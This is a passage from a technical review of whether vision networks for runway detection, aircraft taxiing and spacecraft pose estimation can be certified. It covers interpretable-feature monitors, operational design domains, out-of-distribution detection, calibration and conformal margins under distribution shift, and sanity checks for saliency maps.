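The 82% is hard to interpret. The sorting rule labels half the features as content in any network, even a poor one. Features that are often active may tend to have steadier rates, and frequent activity raises the reliance score, so part of the figure may reflect frequency alone. The network trained from random weights scored almost as high despite its much larger errors, and the researchers acknowledge that the figure cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The rule would also label the bar of lights as content if the lights appeared in all four styles, though a reviewer might still notice them among the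 sample patches. The researchers give a similar example, in which all four styles show only clear skies.

**Monitoring.** The researchers also use the features to decide in flight whether to discard a prediction. They call an image out of model scope if the network has not found the features that its predictions rely on. For each image, they average the embeddings, weighted by the same heatmap shares that determine the corners, break the result down into at most eight features and compute

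$$p = \sigma\left(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability that the image is in scope. The researchers do not allow $b$ to be positive or any $\beta_j$ to be negative, so an image counts as out of scope unless enough useful features are active. With $b = -2$, an image with no useful features gets a probability of 0.12. Two active features with weights of 1.5 and 2 raise this to 0.82.

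Training selected about 34 of the 512 features, and 78% of those were content features. The researchers tested the monitor on runway images and on crops that left out all four corners. It scored the runway image higher in 96% of random pairs of one runway image and one crop. This shows that a small set of readable features can indicate whether the corners are in view, and a reviewer can check which expected features were missing. But a crop without any corners is an easy case. The study does not report how well the monitor detects inaccurate predictions when the runway is visible, or whether it outperforms conventional detectors of unusual images.

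The researchers present the monitor as a response to EASA's guidance that systems that collaborate closely with people should build a "situation representation". EASA uses this term for a system's processed information about its surroundings, its own state and its user. Applying it to a single network's embeddings is the researchers' own interpretation.

Valentin and colleagues state that nobody can yet fully explain every decision of a deep network, because modern networks have too many dimensions and their computations are too non-linear and entangled. They have studied one task and one architecture, and have not switched off individual features to see whether the predictions change as expected. Before such evidence could support certification, they write, developers would also need to specify which features should count as content for a given task, measure how much of the network's internal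 information the 512 features capture, and check whether retraining the network produces similar features.

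## Can the routine range of images be specified and recognised?

In Slingerland and Perry's framework, stability and the recognition of exceptional inputs both depend on a boundary between routine and exceptional images. Conformal margins and tests on sampled images also need this boundary, because they apply only to images like the ones sampled. If nobody can draw it for camera images, it is unclear when any of these results hold in flight.

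### Limits on the flight and limits on the image

It is much easier to write limits for the flight than for the image. Dario and colleagues define an operational design domain for runway detection with four conditions. The runway has its usual markings and is fully visible, the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway, and the weather is clear daylight. The cone sets limits on six numbers:

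| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These limits are precise, but another team may choose different ones. A descent path of 4.5° lies outside this cone but inside the domain that Bougacha and colleagues set for the same task. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the first LARD collection were inside their cone.

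Checking the limits in flight requires other instruments. Dario and colleagues assume that a GPS-like sensor supplies the position, but a landing camera is supposed to keep working when satellite navigation fails. They could not check weather or lighting because the image collection does not record either.

A team also has to show that its data cover the range. Eight parameters with five levels each give $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations. The roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 could represent at most about 28% of them, and even a million images spread evenly would provide fewer than three per combination. Real images are spread unevenly because most approaches take place in ordinary conditions.

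Covering every pair of conditions takes far fewer images than covering every full combination. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, and a few dozen well-chosen images can include all 700. These images could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and a long distance. Valentin also notes that if the training images show dry runways by day and by night, but wet ones only by day, it is unclear whether a wet runway at night is out of distribution, especially if the model handles it well. He suggests withholding random combinations from training and testing the model on them.

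Agogino and colleagues describe a coverage ratio as the share of a dataset that belongs to the permitted combinations of parameters. By that description, a thousand copies of one permitted image would score 100%, so a team would also have to count the permitted combinations in its data.

Even if a dataset covers every combination, countless different images are possible within each one. Images taken at the same distance and angle, in the same light and weather, can still differ in the runway surface, the surrounding fields, the shadows and the dirt on the lens. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* lists more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. No method that the project tested could isolate even some of these factors, and every method needed careful interpretation by experts.

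### An image that meets every listed condition

Agogino and colleagues write that all inputs consistent with the operational design domain are in-distribution "by definition", because developers sample their data according to that domain. But the sampled data can miss inputs that the domain allows. Suppose workers have just resurfaced a band of runway beyond the threshold markings, leaving fresh black asphalt with sharp edges. An aircraft approaches in clear daylight, inside the landing cone, with the markings intact and the whole runway in view, so all four of Dario and colleagues' conditions hold. No training image shows such a band, and the network mistakenly places the runway's two near corners at the band's edge.

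According to that statement, the image is in-distribution. The same paragraph of the NASA report describes out-of-distribution inputs as those found in neither the training data nor the test data. Taken literally, that description covers this image and almost every new frame from a camera. The statement about the domain holds only if the listed parameters capture everything that affects the model. Developers can control how often each listed condition appears in their data, but the frequency of an unlisted feature depends on what the image source happens to contain.

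Agogino and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that a dataset can be complete only relative to the characteristics the team has identified. They also use the category "novelty" for inputs wrongly classed as inside or outside the domain, and treat these as defects in the domain's description. The team could therefore add "no recent resurfacing" to its list. That works if someone thinks of resurfacing in advance, perhaps during a hazard analysis, but otherwise the team learns of the omission from a bad prediction.

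Dario and colleagues put images that fall within the domain but differ from the training data in a separate category with its own monitor. This is safer, since the monitor might flag the black band even though nobody listed it. They also distinguish unfamiliar images from images that the model gets wrong, since the two do not always coincide.

### How detectors score an image

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence, which triggers an alarm when the largest class probability is low. Softmax computes these probabilities from only the differences between class scores, so class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence of 0.67 as 12, 11 and 10. An energy-based detector uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores, which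 is 2.4 for the first set and 12.4 for the second. This value reflects the overall level of the class scores, which is often lower for unfamiliar images.

Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $z$ is the set of internal numbers for the new image, $\mu$ is their average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes their spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has one of 10, a value 3 above average adds 9 to $d^2$ for the first feature but only 0.09 for the second. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the most similar training images. Both methods fail when the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same internal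 numbers as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse.

An autoencoder usually has a high reconstruction error on unfamiliar images, but averaging the error over a whole image can hide a small object. A 20 by 20 pixel patch fills only 0.04% of a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, so even a very poor reconstruction of the patch hardly changes the average.

An ensemble can also act as a detector by raising an alarm when its networks disagree. Valentin and colleagues warn, however, that the model can miss the features it needs even when the image is within the domain and the networks agree.

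If a monitor uses the network's internal features or outputs, an alarm could mean either that the image was unusual or that the network misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for monitors that examine only the input data. They want engineers to judge all other monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions.

### AUROC and false alarms

At each threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of exceptional images that raise an alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of routine images that do. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random exceptional image scores higher than a random routine one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

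For example, three exceptional images might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four routine ones 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The exceptional image scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92.

A pilot sees the alarms produced by a single threshold, so engineers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They lower the threshold until 95% of exceptional images raise an alarm, then measure the share of routine images that also raise one. Some papers instead report the share of exceptional images that raise no alarm when 95% of routine images raise none, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

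A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of routine and exceptional images follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.96 means that a detector set to catch 95% of exceptional images also flags 20% of routine ones. Reducing that 20% to 5% requires an AUROC of 0.99. Valentin notes that the two groups' scores often overlap considerably with simple detectors. The figures also depend on which exceptional images the test team chooses, since a detector that recognises photographs without any runway may still miss a strip of new asphalt.

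False alarms matter even more when exceptional images are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is exceptional, and a detector catches 95% of those with 5% false alarms. Among a million frames, 100 are exceptional and 95 of them raise an alarm. Of the 999,900 routine frames, 49,995 also raise one. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019$$

or about one in 500. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

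Combining frames can reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 frames. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a harmless shadow that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next few.

### Results for runways and spacecraft

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small YOLO runway detector. One checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the landing cone. The second computes an image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third records the ranges of the network's last internal values for correct detections in training, and rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

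The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box where there was none. A box had to have an overlap of at least 0.7 with the runway to count as a detection. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Wrong among rejected images | Wrong among accepted images |
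|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reject about half of the images that the model gets wrong, but also almost 40% of those it gets right, so the error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The landing-cone and image-property monitors do little better than rejecting images at random. Only the monitor of internal values is clearly more likely to reject images the model gets wrong than images it gets right. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

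They then altered the same images. The position data did not change, so the landing-cone monitor could not detect the alterations. The next table shows how the image-property monitor performed.

| Change to the images | Wrong without a monitor | Images rejected | Wrong and still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Mild brightening | 28.1% | 81.0% | 4.3% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
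| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

All percentages are shares of the full test set. The monitor recognises noise and strong fog very well, but it rejects nearly every such image, including those the model handles correctly. Dario and colleagues accept this because they expect such conditions to be rare. At an airport where fog is routine, these rejections would make the system useless. Under the frosted-glass blur, the monitor accepts most of the images that the model gets wrong, and the model is wrong more often on accepted images than on rejected ones. Four simple properties can therefore be enough to detect some kinds of unfamiliar image but almost useless for detecting others.

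A spacecraft test comes closer to the problem of the unlisted feature. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) uses a world model, which here is a network that predicts what the camera should see during an approach. None of its training scenes included a second visiting vehicle. When a docked Dragon spacecraft appeared, the model predicted the scene without it, and the difference between the prediction and the image was concentrated on the Dragon. A single threshold correctly classified 98% of 45 approaches, 20 of which included the Dragon.

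This shows that a detector can respond to an object that was not in its training data. However, the test is small and covers only one type of anomaly. It also uses the highest score from each approach, which is known only after the approach ends. The score became more informative as the Dragon filled more of the view, by which point a spacecraft has less time to react.

*Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) combines an ordinary camera with an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness. Its uncertainty measure rose in harsh lighting and when there was little motion. The measure correlated with the size of the pose error, even in a sequence where the pose estimates were poor, so the researchers suggest using it to warn operators on the ground. This correlation is promising, but engineers would still need a false-alarm rate before choosing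 a warning threshold.

### Generating plausible images for TaxiNet

Formal verification needs a precisely defined set of images, but according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method mathematically describes the range of real-world images a system might encounter. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) tries one approach, using a generative model to define that range for TaxiNet, a small network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway.

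The camera is on the right wing of a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Like the network that Paul and colleagues studied, TaxiNet receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, here $p$ in metres, and its heading error, $\theta$ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

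An aircraft that is 2 m off the centreline and pointing 5° further away from it steers back by 3.7°.

Although the image has only 128 pixels, nobody can list all the arrays of 128 numbers that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulator images. Its discriminator learns to tell generated images from training images, while its generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as training images. The generator's inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

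They simplified the generator and connected its output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a verification tool to handle. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering angles in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that, from anywhere on the runway and with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

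The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how well these represent the training images by computing the distance from each training image to the closest generated one. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The check showed that an alternative generator produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out every view with a dash.

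Even with the better generator, a training image rarely matches a generated image exactly, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. Katz and colleagues leave adding a margin of pixel noise around the generated images to future work. The training images also come from a single 200 m stretch of runway, with other weather and times of day left for future work. The lighting comparison by Paul and colleagues shows how much the time of day can matter.

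Later work has improved the proofs more than the range of images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several steering steps together, which reduces the error that builds up when a tool bounds each step separately. In one taxiing test with larger cells, a two-step analysis proved the aircraft safe at three seconds, while the one-step analysis and an earlier method could not. The paper also includes a generator for 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Neither advance helps with features missing from the training images. If those images contain no fresh asphalt, the generator has no examples to learn it from, and a comparison with the same images will not reveal the omission.

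## Do test results hold when conditions change?

If nobody can fully specify the range of routine images, an aircraft's vision model will eventually process images unlike any in its developers' tests. A stability score, a calibration error or a 90% margin describes the model's behaviour on the test images. The figure may be better, slightly worse or useless on other images.

### Artificial corruptions and natural changes

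Test teams often alter images artificially because real changes are hard to collect. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones, using 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated fog and tiny alterations designed to mislead a network. The natural changes used only unmodified images, such as neighbouring video frames and ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure.

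A classifier that is more accurate on the original images is usually more accurate on the new ones too. To remove this advantage, the researchers measured effective robustness:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{original}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the expected accuracy on the new images of an ordinary model that matches the tested model's accuracy on the original images. If models that score 90% on the original images usually score 80% on the new ones, a model that scores 90% on the original images and 83% on the new ones has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

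Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For the misleading alterations, the correlation was −0.05. Brightness changes and blur were better predictors than most, but training on them gave little protection against natural changes.

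Training against tiny alterations made networks more consistent across video frames, and their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points on one dataset. But the training also made them less accurate in general, so ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the same frames than ordinary ones.

Training on much larger and more varied image collections was the only method that helped against several natural changes, and the gains were small. The largest gain on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained with 300 million extra images, whose accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images showed no gain.

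These results show that a good score on artificial fog is weak evidence of good performance in real fog. They come from everyday photographs, so they don't measure how far fog would shift a model's estimate of a runway corner's position.

### Larger pretrained models

Since 2020, many developers have built models for specific tasks by fine-tuning foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large general datasets. The DINOv2-S landing network described earlier is one example.

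Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, ranging from wildlife photographs to chest X-rays. They then tested them on natural changes, such as images from a different hospital scanner. The fine-tuned foundation models were more accurate and better calibrated on the changed images than networks trained from random weights.

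But pretraining has not solved the problem. Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs selected because an older network misclassified them. Accuracy dropped substantially for all six, including the three newest.

Some foundation models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with text. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that methods for adapting CLIP-type models to new kinds of picture do poorly on corrupted images. A method that helps with a new visual style may therefore not help with blur or noise.

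It can also be unclear what counts as a change for such a model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that many pretraining collections are undisclosed, which makes the models' robustness harder to analyze. If a collection contained near copies of the test images, the test would not measure performance on unfamiliar images. Finding runway corners is not a classification task, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to test these models on naturally difficult images in tasks other than classification.

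### From synthetic to laboratory images of a spacecraft

SPEED+ is a public dataset for measuring the gap between synthetic and real images of a spacecraft. It contains 59,960 computer-generated images of the PRISMA mission's Tango satellite, plus photographs of a Tango mockup in a robotic testbed at Stanford University. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs imitate the diffuse light reflected by Earth, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs imitate direct sunlight. According to *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024), the photographs differ from the synthetic images mainly in their lighting and the spacecraft's surface texture. Overexposure makes the sunlamp set the hardest.

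A model learns from the labelled synthetic images and then predicts the mockup's pose in the photographs. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) explains that the official score is the position error divided by the distance to the target, plus the rotation error in radians. Lower scores are better. For example, a position error of 10 cm at a distance of 5 m contributes 0.02 and a rotation error of 3° contributes 0.052, for a total of 0.072.

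In the 2021 challenge based on SPEED+, teams could use the test photographs but not their labels. TangoUnchained won on lightbox and lava1302 won on sunlamp, according to *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). The errors below come from *FastPose-ViT* (2025), which compares its network with the challenge entries and with SPNv2, a later Stanford model.

| Team or model | Lightbox position | Lightbox rotation | Sunlamp position | Sunlamp rotation |
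|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained | 0.105 m | 3.2° | 0.086 m | 4.3° |
| lava1302 | 0.302 m | 6.7° | 0.065 m | 2.7° |
| VPU | 0.131 m | 4.6° | 0.076 m | 2.8° |
| SPNv2 | 0.150 m | 5.6° | 0.161 m | 9.8° |
| FastPose-ViT, best version | 0.270 m | 12.3° | 0.400 m | 18.3° |

The two kinds of light had different winners. The rotation error of lava1302 was 2.7° in simulated sunlight but 6.7° in diffuse light, although the mockup was the same. Performance in one new condition is therefore a poor predictor of performance in another.

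Newer work has reduced the gap. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that models can now achieve state-of-the-art results without training on real images. In *DOPER* (2026), training on additional synthetic images lowered the score from 0.201 to 0.123 on lightbox and from 0.202 to 0.103 on sunlamp. With no position error, a score of 0.103 would still mean a rotation error of 5.9°.

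The *DOPER* team then adapted the model to the unlabelled test photographs over several rounds. Gross failures fell from 461 to 14 on lightbox and from 153 to 2 on sunlamp, or from several percent of the images to 0.2% or less. The team measured this improvement on the same photographs that the model had adapted to, so the model could do worse on new ones.

The gap may also be larger in orbit than in the laboratory. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* reports that photographs with severe overexposure and glare were removed from SPEED+, though a camera in orbit could still encounter these conditions.

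### The missing comparison for runways

The runway studies discussed here give no separate error figures for synthetic and real images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* comes closest, with detectors trained only on synthetic images and tested on a mix of synthetic and real ones. YOLOv5 scored 99.5% on synthetic validation images and 96.9% on the mixed test set, while YOLOv6 scored 99.0% and 98.1%. Because the test scores combine both kinds of image, the drop on real images alone could be much larger.

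The earlier comparison of five sources of runway images found a gap, but all five sources were synthetic. Airbus could probably compare synthetic images with real ones, using its internal collection of real landing images.

### Calibration under increasing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether models stay calibrated when the images change. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ordinary test photographs. The table shows the expected calibration error of ResNet-50 networks on the resulting 80 versions of ImageNet.

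| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on slightly altered images but much less well on strongly altered ones. It applies the same correction, fitted on ordinary images, to every image. For example, a corrected model might have an average confidence of 0.90 and be right 90% of the time in clear weather. If haze lowers its accuracy to 70% but its average confidence only to 0.85, it is overconfident by 0.15.

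Ensembles held up best on strongly altered images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage does not come simply from their size. On a dataset of online advertisements, however, ensembles ranked in the middle on calibration error.

Hekler and colleagues, however, found that calibration error fell as corruption increased for the newer networks ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which are underconfident on ordinary photographs. On ImageNetV2, these networks' calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test set, while that of older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

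The improvement in calibration is partly accidental. A change in the images usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which brings the two closer together if the network was underconfident. Suppose a network is right on 86% of ordinary images with an average confidence of 0.77. If its accuracy falls to 78% on changed images and its confidence to 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03, even though the network makes more mistakes. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so a larger fall in accuracy than in confidence widens the gap instead. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's calibration error was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without.

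The pattern also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration got worse as errors increased, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the earlier pattern to extensive pretraining on similar images rather than to the networks' design. Runway images are also specialised, so a runway network might behave more like the skin networks.

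Roschewitz and colleagues obtained the best overall calibration from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved the calibration of single networks but often made that of ensembles worse.

Better calibration on changed images often meant worse calibration on ordinary ones. The confidence scores of a landing system tuned for unusual weather could therefore be less accurate on clear days, when most flights take place.

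### A clear-weather margin in haze

Conformal margins depend even more directly on conditions in use matching those in calibration. Suppose that in clear weather, the error in a runway corner's column is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one pixel. With enough clear-weather calibration images and a 90% coverage target, split conformal prediction gives a margin of about 1.64 pixels.

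In haze, suppose the standard deviation doubles to two pixels. The system still adds 1.64 pixels on each side, but the chance that an error is smaller than this is now

$$P\left(|Z| \le \tfrac{1.64}{2}\right) \approx 0.59$$

where $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. Coverage has fallen from 90% to 59%, and nothing in the output reveals it. The coverage theorem is still correct, but the data are no longer exchangeable, because a hazy image's error is likely to rank near the top.

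An average can hide much of this loss. If one approach in five is hazy, overall coverage is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.59 \approx 0.84$$

An airline that checks only the overall figure would see a modest shortfall and might not connect it with haze.

If the network's predicted standard deviation also doubled in haze, margins scaled by it would keep coverage at 90%. But the Airbus landing tests in fog showed that a network's predicted uncertainty does not always rise and fall with its errors.

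The conformal runway experiment does not test this kind of change, because it measured coverage on images from the same test collection.

### Weighted and adaptive margins

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a weighted version of conformal prediction in 2019. It gives each calibration image $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common such images are in operation}}{\text{how common they are in the calibration set}}$$

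The margin is then the smallest that covers the errors of images carrying 90% of the total weight. This total includes the new image, whose error counts as infinite.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images are hazy, with the same errors as before, and half of all approaches are hazy in winter. Each hazy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The ordinary margin would be 1.8 pixels and cover only 78% of winter approaches. The weighted margin is 2.6 pixels and restores average coverage to 90%, but coverage is still uneven, at 99% in clear weather and 81% in haze. The margin is also less certain, because the weighted set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted images.

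The method requires knowing how the mix of images has changed. Engineers can estimate this without true answers by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from new ones. But the calibration set has to include some images like the new ones. If it contains no hazy images, weighting can't show how large the errors in haze are. In that case, exact weights would make the margin infinite, but estimated weights may produce a finite margin that is wrong.

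The weights also work only if the relation between images and errors stays the same. If someone knocks the camera slightly out of alignment, the images look much as before, but every computed position is wrong, and the weights do not correct for the error.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published an adaptive version in 2021. It makes no assumption about how conditions change, and instead adjusts the permitted error rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

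$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \mathrm{miss}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the true value lay outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which tends to widen the next margin, and a success raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the margin becomes infinite.

If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the overall miss rate after 10,000 predictions is within about one percentage point of 10%, however the conditions changed. After 1,000 predictions, it could be off by nine points. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any particular landing. In the haze example, coverage would take roughly 40 hazy images to rise from 59% to 80%.

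| Version | What it needs to know about the change | True answers needed from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | That conditions have not changed | None |
| Weighted | How much more or less common each kind of image has become | None, if the calibration set already covers them |
| Adaptive | Nothing in advance | One after every prediction |

At 30 images per second, 40 images take less than two seconds. But a landing system cannot use the adaptive version in this way, because it does not have the true corner positions during the approach and needs the network to estimate them.

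### Recalibration and the shortage of true answers

Defenders of these measures reply that the methods remain valid when conditions change, although the earlier results may not. Ovadia and colleagues accept that, with enough independent labelled images from the new conditions, engineers can measure how well confidence matches accuracy and correct any mismatch. In the haze example, a calibration set of hazy images would give a margin of about 3.3 pixels and restore 90% coverage in haze. Engineers can also repeat some stability tests without labels.

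Measuring calibration and coverage requires many images with known true answers. Checking a coverage of 90% to within two percentage points takes about 900 independent images. Frames from one approach are not independent, so the team would need images from many hazy approaches.

After a landing, engineers can compute the true corner positions from the runway survey and the aircraft's recorded position and orientation. The recorded data must be more accurate than the camera system under test. In the simulated view from 1 km away described earlier, one pixel at the near end of the runway corresponds to about 14 cm. The GPS reference in the Florida trials had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, which is more than 70 pixels at that scale. People can mark the corners by hand instead, but haze hides the corners from them too, so their labels are least reliable for hazy images, which are the ones the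 team most needs labeled.

True answers are even scarcer in orbit. In the Stanford testbed, the equipment provides the mockup's pose, but only with limited accuracy. *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022) gives error thresholds of 0.169° and about 0.2% of the distance, based on the testbed's calibration. A spacecraft approaching an old satellite has no such equipment, and may be the first to photograph that satellite up close.

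Some methods assume that labelled images are available. *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) uses labelled lightbox photographs to adapt a pose network. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025) sets aside training sets of 250 and 500 sunlamp photographs. These sets are small for a laboratory, but a mission might have no labelled images before its first approach.

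Other methods adapt to unlabelled images. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022), the paper that introduced SPNv2, refines the model only once images from the new conditions become available, as would happen on a mission. This may improve the predictions, but engineers still don't know how accurate they are. In the *DOPER* experiment, the sunlamp score was better after the sixth round of adaptation than after the seventh, which the researchers could see only because they had the true poses. Adaptation also changes the model's weights, so the earlier stability tests, proofs and calibration results no longer apply to the model in use.

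Recalibration also takes time because it requires labelled images from the new conditions. It suits lasting changes, such as a new camera or airport, because engineers can collect those images before they rely on the system. Fog may arrive and clear within an hour, before anyone has labelled the images.

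## Are explanations accurate, and do they help people?

Ground truth is even scarcer for explanations than for hazy runway images. Surveyors can measure a runway corner's position, but no instrument records which pixels a network relied on. Researchers therefore use two kinds of indirect test for attribution maps, and a map can pass either kind while failing the other. Some tests measure whether a map reflects the network's computation, and others measure whether it helps a person predict the model's behavior or catch its mistakes.

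### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a network should change when the network's weights do, because the weights store what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step.

Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps but not guided backpropagation maps, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

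Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a network. This is a particular danger for runway images because the painted edges are among the sharpest lines in the picture. An edge detector would therefore highlight what an engineer hopes to see, regardless of what the landing network relies on.

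Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In maps of a photographed bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several groups of layers had their weights randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, were scrambled almost immediately. The method therefore seems to pass only if the test includes signs.

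### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make an accurate saliency method fail a sanity check. If an image contains one digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so accurate maps of the two would look alike. They built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

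Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that the usual similarity score is close to its lowest for maps of unrelated noise, so a method that drew random dots would pass with an excellent result. This partly explains why gradient maps, which are noisy, do well.

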